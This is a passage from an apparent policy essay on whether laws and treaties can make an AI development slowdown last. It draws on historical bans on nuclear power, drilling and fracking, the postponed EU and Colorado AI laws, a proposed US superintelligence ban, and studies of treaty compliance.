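Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not bind later ones. He proposed that every law should expire after 19 years. Entrenchment instead makes a law hard for later governments to repeal. In the running example, a newly elected government that puts the slowdown's benefit at 9 has a mandate to end it, but a two-thirds rule would let the side that lost the election block the repeal.

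Madison answered that later generations can fairly inherit obligations from acts that benefit them, and that regular expiry would make property and contracts insecure. For AI, another reply is that failing to slow down can also bind successors. A later majority can speed up development again after a slowdown, but it can't recall a dangerous model's published weights. This argument is strongest for short limits on irreversible steps. It is weaker for limits lasting many years, because a country that falls behind a rival may never regain its position.

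Requiring a delay before a law can be repealed may be easier to defend than requiring a large majority. Sweden's parliament can change the constitution by simple majority, but it must pass the same change twice, with a general election between the votes. Under such a rule, however, a newly elected government would have to wait years to repeal a law, which could be too long for AI.

### What a drafter has to choose

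A slowdown law's term should outlast the wait for its benefits. If the law in the running example expires after one year, legislators vote on renewal when they have seen all of the cost and none of the benefit. A three-year term brings three slowdowns, with a total net gain of 12, before supporters need a renewal, but an outdated rule may also last for three years. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can keep influencing behaviour once they end. A company that has built a good testing team may keep it, for example, though it would have little reason to keep idling its data centres.

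If a law has an expiry date, somebody has to judge whether it is working. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, recommends sunset clauses for AI laws, with clear criteria from the start and independent evaluators such as university research centres. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, doubts that expiry dates bring the benefits their supporters expect. A review is more likely to matter if it comes out at least a year before the law expires, while the burden of another year under the law still looks small, and if the reviewers don't depend on the government for their jobs.

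The review could also decide whether the law expires or continues by default. Underhill and Ayres tested a conditional sunset, in which a law's expiry depends on an evaluation of it. An AI slowdown with this kind of sunset would expire if the reviewers found that its benefit no longer justified its cost, and would otherwise continue until the legislature repealed it. If the benefit fell from 14 to 9, the slowdown would end without anyone having to override it. The reviewers would then be the obvious target for a government that wanted to escape the commitment, just as the head of an AI agency would be.

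The majority that can be required for repeal depends on the country. Germany could write a two-thirds requirement into its constitution, perhaps only for the first three years, so that a temporary limit did not become permanent by accident. Britain and the United States would need something weaker, such as a rule that a repeal takes effect a year after the vote. A determined majority could cancel the delay in the same bill, much as Britain's Parliament set aside its two-thirds rule for early elections in 2019, but it would have to do so in a public vote.

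## How long legal halts to technologies have lasted

A legislature that can't entrench a slowdown can still pass an ordinary law and hope that later majorities leave it alone. Governments have halted other technologies this way, including nuclear power, offshore drilling and human embryo editing. These halts are the closest comparison to a legislated AI slowdown, because each government gave up something that companies or voters might later want back.

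### Ten halts

The last column gives the time until a government first overrode the halt, let it lapse or lifted it.

| Halt | Start | Form | Moment of temptation | Outcome | Years held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear plants, California | 1976 | Until a means of waste disposal is approved | Power shortages in 2000–01; new demand from data centres | Still in force | 50 |
| New nuclear plants, Wisconsin | 1983 | Similar condition | Hopes for new reactor designs | Repealed in 2016 | 33 |
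| New nuclear plants, Illinois | 1987 | Similar condition | Climate targets; demand from data centres | Eased for small reactors in 2023, for large ones in 2026 | 36 |
| Drilling off most US coasts | 1981 | Yearly renewal | Record petrol prices in 2008 | Lapsed in 2008 | Nearly 27 |
| US trials of edited embryos | 2015 | Yearly renewal | Little so far | Still in force | Nearly 11 |
| US funding for making certain viruses more dangerous | 2014 | Until review rules exist | Stalled research projects | Lifted in 2017, when the rules were ready | 3 |
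| Nuclear power, Belgium | 2003 | Closure dates from 2015 to 2025 | First closures; gas crisis of 2022 | Two of seven reactors closed on time; repealed in 2025 | Nearly 11 |
| Nuclear power, Germany | 2002 | Output allowances, later closure dates | Change of government in 2009; gas crisis of 2022 | Extended in 2010, restored in 2011, completed in 2023 | 8 |
| New nuclear plants, Switzerland | 2018 | Ban with no end date | Energy crisis from 2022 | Government asked parliament in 2025 to lift it | At least 7 |
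| Fracking, England | 2019 | Ministers' policy | Gas prices in 2022 | Lifted for five weeks, then restored | Nearly 3 |

These ten cases cover several legal forms and have clear starting dates, but they aren't a random sample. All come from rich democracies, and six concern nuclear power, so one event, such as the gas crisis of 2022, affects several cases at once. Halts become famous when people fight over them, so the list probably misses bans that lapsed unnoticed and bans that nobody wanted to lift. It also leaves out halts that states agreed to by treaty, such as the phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals.

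A halt can last for decades because it requires little sacrifice, as several of these did. The durations are therefore less encouraging for anyone who wants to slow AI than they look.

### California's waste condition

In June 1976, days before Californians voted on a ballot measure that could have closed the state's existing reactors, legislators passed a milder law. Voters then rejected the measure. Under the law, California can't permit a new nuclear plant until its Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste, the most radioactive kind. The legislature can reject that finding. Power companies challenged the law, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Radiation safety was a federal matter, but the Court accepted that the law's purpose was to protect the state from the economic risk of reactors with nowhere to send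 their waste.

California's condition for allowing new reactors, federal approval of a way to dispose of nuclear waste, has stayed unmet for fifty years. In 1982 Congress promised that the federal government would start taking waste from power companies by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site in 1987, but Nevada fought the plan and the Obama administration gave it up in 2010. A California governor who wanted new reactors could not have met the condition by appointing a friendlier Energy Commission, because the commission had to find that the federal government had given its approval, and it had not.

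The state could still have repealed the law at any time. It had little reason to, since no American power company ordered a reactor for about thirty years after 1978. When a group of businesspeople in Fresno hoped to build one in the 2000s, a bill to lift the ban died in committee.

California's treatment of Diablo Canyon, its one remaining nuclear plant, suggests that the state's ban on new reactors has lasted largely because keeping it sacrifices little. The 1976 law that imposed the ban doesn't apply to Diablo Canyon, but the plant's owner agreed in 2016 to close it by 2025, and regulators approved the plan in 2018. The state had rolling blackouts in 2020 and feared more, so in 2022 the legislature voted by large majorities to keep the plant open for up to five more years. It left the ban in place. Closing Diablo Canyon would have removed electricity within three years, whereas lifting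 the ban would have added none for perhaps a decade.

Other states had conditions much like California's and have dropped them. Wisconsin repealed its law in 2016, West Virginia repealed its law in 2022, and Illinois lifted its ban in two steps. None of them waited for a waste site. Kentucky eased its condition in 2017, so a plant now needs a plan for storing its waste instead of a means of permanent disposal.

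These repeals seem to reflect changed views of nuclear power more than impatience. Many supporters had decided that climate change made it more valuable, or that storing waste at the plant was safe enough. In Wisconsin, no company was waiting to start building, so the legislature gained almost nothing that year. If the supporters were right, the old condition was blocking reactors for a reason that no longer had much to do with risk. An AI slowdown that ends only when some future event occurs carries the same danger, because the event may fail to happen for reasons unrelated to whether AI is safe.

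### Two bans that Congress renews every year

From 1981 Congress used its yearly budget laws to stop the Interior Department from spending money on leasing parts of the seabed for oil and gas. The ban began off California and grew to cover most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts and part of the Gulf of Mexico. President George H. W. Bush added a separate ban in 1990. Congress renewed its own ban every year for a quarter of a century, under both parties.

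In July 2008 the average price of petrol in the United States passed $4.11 a gallon, a record at the time. President George W. Bush lifted the presidential ban on offshore drilling that month, and Republicans campaigned on drilling. The Democrats who controlled Congress faced an election in November, and to renew Congress's own ban they would have had to defend it in a bill that kept the government open. They left the ban out of the bill, and it expired on 30 September.

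Lifting the ban could not have made petrol cheaper that autumn. The government's Energy Information Administration had estimated in 2007 that opening the closed waters would have no significant effect on production or prices before 2030. The ban's cost to the country had therefore hardly changed, but keeping it had become much riskier politically for legislators, because voters angry about prices could now blame it.

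The embryo ban uses the same method. Since December 2015, a clause in the yearly budget law has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Normally, a company may begin a drug trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the agency objects. Under the clause, these applications count as never received, so the 30 days never start.

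This ban has met much less opposition. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and scientists around the world condemned the experiment. When a House subcommittee left the ban out of its bill in 2019, the full committee put it back within two weeks. The ban hurts some people, including families with inherited mitochondrial diseases, who can't get a treatment that Britain allows. But they are few, and most voters have never heard of the ban.

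In the running example, a government renews a yearly ban as long as its immediate cost is below 8.4. If the embryo ban costs 1, Congress can renew it indefinitely without a commitment device. The drilling ban might have cost 5 when oil was cheap and 10 in 2008, and its legal form did not protect it when the cost rose. The two bans therefore differ mainly in cost. The embryo ban may soon become a better test, because several American start-ups began working on embryo editing in 2025 and their investors want results.

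An AI slowdown would resemble the drilling ban in 2008 more than the embryo ban, because large companies already make AI products and millions of people pay for them.

### Nuclear exits with closing dates

Belgium's exit law of January 2003 ordered each of the country's seven reactors to close after 40 years, between 2015 and 2025. The law allowed exceptions if the electricity supply was at risk. As the first dates approached, parliament gave the three oldest reactors ten more years. Two others closed on time, in September 2022 and January 2023. The last two were due to close in 2025, but after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided in March 2022 to run them until 2035. The three oldest shut in 2025, when their extensions ended. By then parliament had repealed the exit law, by 102 votes to 8 with 31 abstentions.

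The first extension looks like the reversal that present bias predicts, since legislators scheduled the closures twelve years ahead and postponed them when the date came close. The second extension fits less well, partly because the war had changed the circumstances. Running an old reactor for another decade also takes years of preparation, so ministers had to decide about three years before the closing date, when both the costs and the benefits of closure were still in the future.

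A 2002 German law limited how much electricity each nuclear reactor could produce before it had to close, which would have ended nuclear power in the country in the early 2020s. Angela Merkel's second government, which took office in 2009, extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. A few months after the extension took effect, the Fukushima accident in Japan led Merkel to shut the oldest reactors immediately. In the summer of 2011, nearly all parties voted for fixed closing dates, the last of them in December 2022.

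Germany was again tempted to keep its nuclear reactors open in 2022, when electricity prices soared after Russia cut off most of the country's gas. Three reactors were still running. The Free Democrats, a coalition party, wanted to keep them open for longer, while the Greens wanted them closed. Chancellor Olaf Scholz let them run for three and a half more months, and they shut on 15 April 2023.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is some of the better evidence that a dated halt can hold under pressure, but the date was only part of the reason it held. The plants' owners had spent a decade preparing to close. They had stopped ordering fuel, let staff plan for retirement and accepted compensation, and they showed little interest in continuing. The Greens would also have left or badly damaged the government over a long extension. By 2022, a reversal needed new fuel, inspections and a willing owner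 as well as a vote in parliament.

It is less clear that Germany was right to keep to its nuclear phase-out. Reactors emit very little carbon, and the country was still burning coal. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called the phase-out a mistake. If he is right, the law was a commitment device that bound the government to the wrong plan.

Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear plants in May 2017, and it took effect in January 2018. It sets no closing dates for existing reactors, which can run as long as the regulator considers them safe. Voters had rejected a proposal to set such dates the year before. The ban therefore disrupted little, since no company was planning a new plant. After the energy crisis, campaigners collected enough signatures for a vote on ending the ban, and in August 2025 the government asked parliament to lift it by changing the law. Opponents can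 force a referendum on such a change with 50,000 signatures, so overriding a ban takes longer in Switzerland than in most countries, and ministers have to defend the change in public.

### Five weeks of legal fracking

Fracking means pumping liquid into rock at high pressure to release gas. In August 2019 it caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake near Blackpool. That November the British government said it would approve no more fracking in England without compelling new evidence that it was safe, and the governing Conservatives repeated the promise in their election manifesto. The moratorium was not set out in a statute, so ministers could end it with a statement.

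Liz Truss lifted the moratorium on fracking on 22 September 2022, sixteen days after becoming prime minister, because gas was scarce and expensive. A British Geological Survey review published the same day offered little new evidence that anyone could predict the earthquakes fracking causes. Many Conservative MPs represented places where companies might drill, and they had promised their voters to keep the moratorium. On 19 October the whips tried to force them to vote against a Labour motion on fracking, which led to chaos in the voting lobbies. Truss, already badly weakened by a failed budget, resigned the next day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium within a week.

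The halt had almost no legal protection, yet it was reinstated. Overriding it hurt ministers politically within a month, which is unusually fast. The MPs might have been more forgiving if the gas had been ready that winter, but new wells would have taken years to produce much.

No company fracked a well during those five weeks. The end of a halt often makes little practical difference at first. By the end of 2025, 17 years after Congress dropped its ban, the US government had not sold a new oil lease off the Atlantic or Pacific coast, partly because the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill made such sales unpopular again. Wisconsin has no new reactor either. Energy projects need permits, equipment and years of investment, and companies hesitate to spend the money if the next government might restore the ban.

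AI companies could restart much faster than energy companies, because their chips, data and staff would still be in place during a slowdown. They could begin a large training run within days of its end. A five-week lapse might be enough to make real progress, and restoring the limit afterwards would not undo it. The energy cases therefore probably overstate how robust an AI slowdown would be. The owners of Germany's nuclear plants helped to make the exit permanent by dismantling them, but no AI company would dismantle its equipment for a limit it expected to be temporary.

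### The EU moves its dates

Legislators have postponed a major AI law in Colorado, as they did with the EU's AI Act. Neither law is a halt, but both set burdens to begin later, so they too depended on legislators keeping a commitment when it came due.

| Law | Original date | Date now | Stated reasons | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Late standards and late national authorities | Duties not yet in force |
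| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | The same | Duties not yet in force |
| Colorado AI Act | 1 February 2026 | 30 June 2026, then 1 January 2027 | High costs; no agreement on changes | Original repealed; weaker version about to start |

The EU changed its dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. In the preamble, legislators cited both the missing standards and countries' delays in setting up the authorities to supervise companies. Keeping the old date would have raised costs by more than the legislators thought justified.

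There was in fact a shortage of standards. The Commission had asked for them in May 2023, but the first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, after the postponement. The European Parliament's research service reports that the rest are still in development.

In the running example, suppose complying without standards costs 15 instead of 10. Even a patient government would then wait, because the benefit is only 14. Once the standards exist, the cost falls back to 10, and only an impatient government would postpone again. The December 2027 deadline will therefore be a much clearer test of whether the government is impatient than the August 2026 deadline was.

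This explanation doesn't fully rule out impatience on the EU's part, however. Setting up a national authority costs money now and brings benefits later, so a present-biased government will tend to put that off too. When the deadline comes, the lack of preparation is a good reason for delay, but the governments citing it are partly responsible for it. Politicians also justified the change as protecting Europe's competitiveness, which has nothing to do with standards. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, complained that the Omnibus left them mostly unchanged when it delayed them.

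The same regulation tightened the law elsewhere by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. Those bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. Legislators were evidently willing to impose new restrictions within months when they affected a few disreputable products.

The delay may also have a lasting effect, because high-risk systems of a type already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers change the design significantly. A later start probably exempts more systems, since companies have longer to launch them.

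The Commission had originally proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the member governments kept only the final dates. That was arguably the firmer choice, because it leaves no decision for anyone to put off, but an ordinary law can move those dates as easily as one moved the original dates.

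### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in May 2024. It would have made companies assess and disclose how they used AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had doubts about the state's AI law from the beginning. Almost as soon as he had signed it, he, its main sponsor and the attorney general promised in a letter to revise it, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). An attempt to do so in the spring of 2025 failed. That August, Polis called legislators back for a special session, mainly to repair the state budget, and asked them to deal with the AI law as well. An apparent deal on the Sunday night had collapsed by Monday morning, The Colorado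 Sun (2025) reported. Legislators instead postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, by 48 votes to 14 in the House and 29 to 3 in the Senate. Nearly all those who voted against the delay were Democrats who thought that the technology companies had refused to compromise. Polis's position was that the law would impose high costs on businesses and on state and local government, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

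As the second date approached, Elon Musk's xAI sued, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement based on the proposals of a working group that Polis had set up. It passed in less than two weeks, by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1 in the two chambers. The replacement drops the requirement that companies explain in advance how their systems help make decisions. It requires them to tell people when they use AI for an important decision and to give them a way to appeal. The new start date is 1 January 2027.

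That date still stood in late November, when Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, noted that the original law had never taken effect. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or else a written rule on lenient enforcement. The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on the Chamber's behalf that such a statement doesn't bind later enforcement. Safety advocates have a similar distrust of government promises to be strict.

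Colorado's delay is better explained by the fact that supporters and opponents never agreed on the law, and each deadline gave opponents another chance to bargain. The approaching deadlines made the legislature act, and each time it postponed or reduced the burden. By May 2026 the court order had also weakened the supporters' position, however patient they were. Missing standards explain little of the delay. It is not a clear case of impatience either, because a present-biased government would have been happy with the law in 2024, when its costs were still almost two years away, and the governor already disliked it then.

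### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Congress has not passed it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would last until a new federal agency was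 running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

The permanent ban would be disruptive from its first day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president thought the model might already count as artificial general intelligence. If so, the ban's definition could cover a product that people were already using. The embryo ban and California's reactor ban were less disruptive at first because hardly anyone was ready to do what they prohibited.

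The pause has a condition, as California's law does, but California's depends on an event that the state doesn't control and that the federal government has failed to bring about for decades. The bill's condition depends on the federal government setting up its own agency, which it can do quickly if it wants to. The Department of Homeland Security opened two months after Congress created it in November 2002. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year to open, and the Senate didn't confirm a director for another two years.

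The pause on virus research is a closer match. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, until officials had worked out how to review them. They finished in December 2017, a little over three years later, and funding resumed, as the halt's designers had intended. But the condition for ending the halt required only that a review process exist, and did not settle how much research it would cover. The review panel examined only a handful of projects in its first several years, and critics argued that the rules let officials leave out most of the research that worried people.

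An impatient government could end the AI pause in the same way. In the running example, it gains 1.6 by escaping a year of slowdown. If it would lose less than that by appointing a head for the agency and publishing thin rules, it will do so and declare the condition met. The agency would be a cabinet department, so the president could choose a head who wanted to finish quickly and dismiss one who didn't. "Clear rules" is also a weak test, since clear rules can still allow almost anything.

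Still, the condition in the Sanders bill gives companies an incentive to help end the delay. Late preparation under the EU's law postponed the duties, so companies that disliked them had no reason to hurry the standards along, whereas late preparation under the Sanders bill would prolong the pause, and the companies losing money would press the government to get the regulator working. A president who ignored the agency and left its posts empty, as presidents did with the Medicare board, would keep the pause in place. But senators who oppose AI altogether might refuse to confirm anyone, and the pause could then outlive its purpose, much as Wisconsin's legislators came to think their reactor ban had.

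A bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 set a tougher condition for ending a halt. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. A president couldn't meet that condition alone, but Congress could meet it by passing a weak law, and the same votes could repeal the moratorium.

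A condition for ending the pause would be harder to meet with little work if the statute listed what the agency had to finish first, such as developing working tests for particular dangers and having an outside laboratory repeat them. The list wouldn't help the bill pass, because the pause would still start immediately. A later start would make the bill easier to vote for, but Congress could then postpone the start date.

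## What treaties have held governments to

A national legislature can end a halt without asking anyone abroad. If a treaty requires the halt, other governments may object, retaliate or stop complying themselves. But most treaties let a member leave, often within months. Whether a treaty binds a government therefore depends on what that government would lose by leaving or cheating, and how soon.

### How a treaty can bind a government against itself

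In some countries, judges enforce treaties against their own government. The European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 1953, lets individuals sue governments in an international court. Moravcsik, in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), reports that governments have changed laws, reopened trials or paid compensation in hundreds of cases. When the court ruled that Britain could not exclude gay people from its armed forces, the government immediately announced it would comply. American law gives treaties less protection, because presidents have long withdrawn from them without Congress and courts have so far refused to decide whether this is legal.

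Other states can also retaliate. In the running example, if rivals respond a year later by speeding up their own AI development, the harm has to be at least 2.7 to deter the government from refusing the slowdown. Retaliation is no threat if the rivals wanted to speed up anyway. It also makes little sense for some treaties, such as those on human rights, since a state gains nothing by mistreating its own citizens in response to a neighbour's violation.

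Leaving a treaty can damage a country's reputation. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations*, using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, that the other members ratify fewer agreements with a state that has left, though their reactions vary widely. The ministers who decided to leave may be out of office before the country misses out on those agreements, so an impatient government will give that loss little weight.

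Some governments sign treaties because they fear what their successors might do. Moravcsik found that new democracies were the strongest supporters of binding enforcement in the 1949–50 negotiations over the European human rights convention. They wanted to protect themselves against a return to dictatorship. Long-established democracies sided with dictatorships in opposing binding enforcement. This pattern may not extend far beyond postwar Europe, but it fits Seip's remark that the constraints people seek in politics are always meant for others. A government that favoured an AI slowdown and expected to lose the next election would have the same reason to sign a treaty.

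### Notice periods

An earlier section showed that an impatient government will keep a worthwhile slowdown if it has to announce its exit far enough ahead. The table's last column gives the share of a costly year that a government could still avoid by announcing its exit on the first day of that year.

| Treaty | Notice period | Share of the year avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Three-quarters |
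| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | 6 months | Half |
| Landmine ban | 6 months, or until the end of any war the state is fighting | Half |
| Kyoto Protocol (greenhouse gases) | 1 year, after the first three years | None |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 1 year, after the first four years | None |
| Energy Charter Treaty (foreign investment) | 1 year, but existing investments stay protected for 20 more | None |

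With six months' notice, the government in the example can avoid half the cost, which is 5, by giving up half the benefit, which is 7 before discounting and 4.2 after. It therefore leaves by July. With a year's notice, leaving would avoid a discounted cost of 6 but give up a discounted benefit of 8.4, so it stays. Only the last three treaties in the table would hold this government.

Arms treaties have short notice periods because a state whose rival is cheating can't safely wait a year to leave. Many also require a departing state to explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. But the state itself judges whether such events have happened, so the requirement does little more than make it give a reason in public.

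### How often states leave

Between 1945 and 2004, states ratified multilateral treaties 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times. Of the 5,416 such treaties concluded in that period, 191 (3.5%) lost at least one member. From 1975 on, some state left a treaty about once every ten days.

These figures are weak evidence of whether treaties bind. In many exits, a state left an outdated treaty because it had joined the revised version. The count also leaves out states that stayed in and cheated, and threats to leave, which can be enough to change a treaty. A low exit rate could mean that leaving harms a state's interests, or that staying requires very little.

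### Would they have behaved that way anyway?

Suppose ten governments consider a treaty that requires the slowdown, which costs 10. Five think it brings a benefit of 20, and they sign. The other five think it brings 9, and they stay out. When the year arrives, all five signatories comply, because 0.6 × 20 is 12, which is more than the cost. The treaty has changed nothing, though, because they would have slowed down without it.

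Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties, but argued that treaties often require little more than states would have done without them. Where a treaty did require more and states broke it, self-interest and enforcement mattered a great deal.

The most careful argument about whether treaties hold governments to their promises concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. A state that accepts it promises to let people buy foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and similar bills. Governments are tempted to break this promise when foreign currency runs short. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF rarely punishes violations.

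*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) found that states which had accepted the obligation were much less likely to impose restrictions, by as much as 27 percentage points. The effect was strongest soon after a government had removed earlier restrictions. Simmons attributed compliance not to the IMF but to markets, which punish a government that breaks a clear legal promise. Governments were also more likely to comply if others in their region did.

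Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the states that accepted Article VIII already differed from the others before they accepted. The data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. The share of future members with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in about the last four years before they accepted, when they already behaved like members. The IMF encouraged countries to accept only once they seemed ready, so the treaty may have screened out the others. In a statistical model that allows for unmeasured differences, such as a government's belief in open markets, the treaty reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing later.

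Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that removes its restrictions because it is about to accept a treaty is also responding to the treaty. They objected that von Stein's model could not produce reliable estimates, and that most of the difference between von Stein's results and the original ones came from other choices, such as how to allow for the passage of time. With those choices held fixed, accounting for selection lowered the estimated first-year effect only from about 14 points to 10. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, the results were close to the original ones.

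Article VIII probably changed behaviour, though perhaps only in the first year or two after a country opened up. It even somewhat constrained governments that hadn't chosen it. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that its effect weakened but didn't disappear when power passed from the right to the left. But currency traders can punish a broken promise within hours, and no market does the same for AI safety.

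### The 2022 review

A 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* collected 224 studies of the effects of treaties. One of the researchers told *Nautilus* that about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to be pooled, and that these covered 53 treaties. According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, though some of these may lack good studies.

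Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. But the finding on enforcement is based on only two treaties, both environmental. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, compared with two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28.

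The review also found larger effects when researchers measured them at signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing influence governments more than the later legal obligation does. Von Stein's argument would also explain the pattern, since states' records would look best just after they had prepared to join. Either explanation is discouraging for a slowdown, which needs the treaty to work years later, when complying becomes difficult.

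### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. At first, it required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

They could do this quickly because the protocol separates adjustments from amendments. Members can tighten the limit on a chemical the protocol already covers by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries. The new limit binds every member after six months, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

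The protocol also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. No state has ever left, and one that did would lose its suppliers and export customers, so its own companies would have a reason to object. Taiwan, which can't join because it isn't in the United Nations, phased out CFCs anyway to avoid the trade limits. Developing countries got ten extra years and a fund that has received over $4 billion from richer members to pay for the change.

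This was a weak test for most countries, because substitutes turned out to be cheaper than many companies had feared and the biggest chemical firms sold them. The exceptions were better tests. Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members let it keep making CFCs for a while, donors paid to close its factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000.

American farmers objected more strongly to losing methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, which rich countries were due to give up in 2005. The United States asked to keep using more than a third of the amount it had used before, and the other members granted most of the request. They reviewed the exemption every year, and it shrank each time until the last one, for 2016. The United States stayed in the treaty and completed the phase-out eleven years late. This is among the best evidence that a treaty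 has bound a powerful state, although methyl bromide mattered to only a few industries.

### Canada and Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required Canada to keep its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 at 6% below their 1990 level. A Liberal government ratified it in December 2002 but did little to cut emissions, which in 2009 were about 17% above the 1990 level. Canada could still comply by buying emission credits from other countries.

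On 12 December 2011 Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country would leave the Kyoto Protocol, saying that staying would cost about C$14 billion. The exit took effect a year later, 16 days before the protocol's first five-year period ended. Canada paid nothing, because the penalty for missing its target was a stricter target in the next period, and it had already refused to accept any target for that period.

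A domestic law had not helped. In 2007 the opposition parties, which had more seats than the governing Conservatives, passed an act requiring the government to meet the target. Environmental campaigners sued to enforce it, but a federal court ruled in 2008 that enforcement was a matter for Parliament, not judges. The Conservatives won a majority in 2011 and repealed the act the following year.

Impatience explains Canada's delay in making the cuts Kyoto required better than it explains the country's later exit. After 2002, a government that supported the treaty kept putting off the cuts and so let the cost of complying grow. But when ministers gave notice of withdrawal, most of that cost was still years away, because members would not settle their accounts until about 2015. The Conservatives had opposed Kyoto from the start. They also pointed out that it put no limits on the United States,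 which had never ratified it, or on China.

A one-year notice period didn't protect the commitment, because leaving cancelled a debt that had built up over four years. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, by contrast, governments can still face claims after they leave. Italy left at the start of 2016, and in 2022 a tribunal ordered it to pay an oil company about €190 million, though another panel annulled the award in 2025.

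### The EU's deficit rules

EU members promised to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. Germany, worried about sharing a currency with less careful governments, insisted on a procedure that could end in fines. By 2003, Germany and France had broken the limit. The European Commission proposed moving them a step closer to sanctions, but on 25 November the finance ministers voted to put the procedure on hold.

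The Commission took the ministers to the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court annulled their decision to suspend the procedure, but it couldn't make them vote for the next step. Governments rewrote the rules in 2005 to allow more exceptions.

After the debt crisis, the EU made it harder for governments to block fines. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission proposes on a eurozone country stands unless a large majority of governments votes against it. In the first real test of this rule, in 2016, the Commission proposed fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, which had missed their targets. That same year its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said it had been lenient towards France "because it is France".

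By the end of 2025, no EU country had paid a fine for its deficit. The EU had fined Spain €19 million and Austria about €27 million, but for misreporting figures in one region of each country. Those fines were small, and ministers could have avoided them without defending an unpopular budget. In 2024 the EU cut the standard fine for deficits to at most 0.05% of GDP every six months, partly in the hope that a smaller fine was more likely to be imposed.

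The deficit rules are perhaps the best example of governments breaking a treaty commitment out of impatience, since no foreign rival was involved and the promise was their own. But growth was weak in 2003, and many economists thought spending cuts would weaken it further. The ministers who voted also knew they might need the same leniency later, so they had little reason to punish one another.

### Three arms treaties

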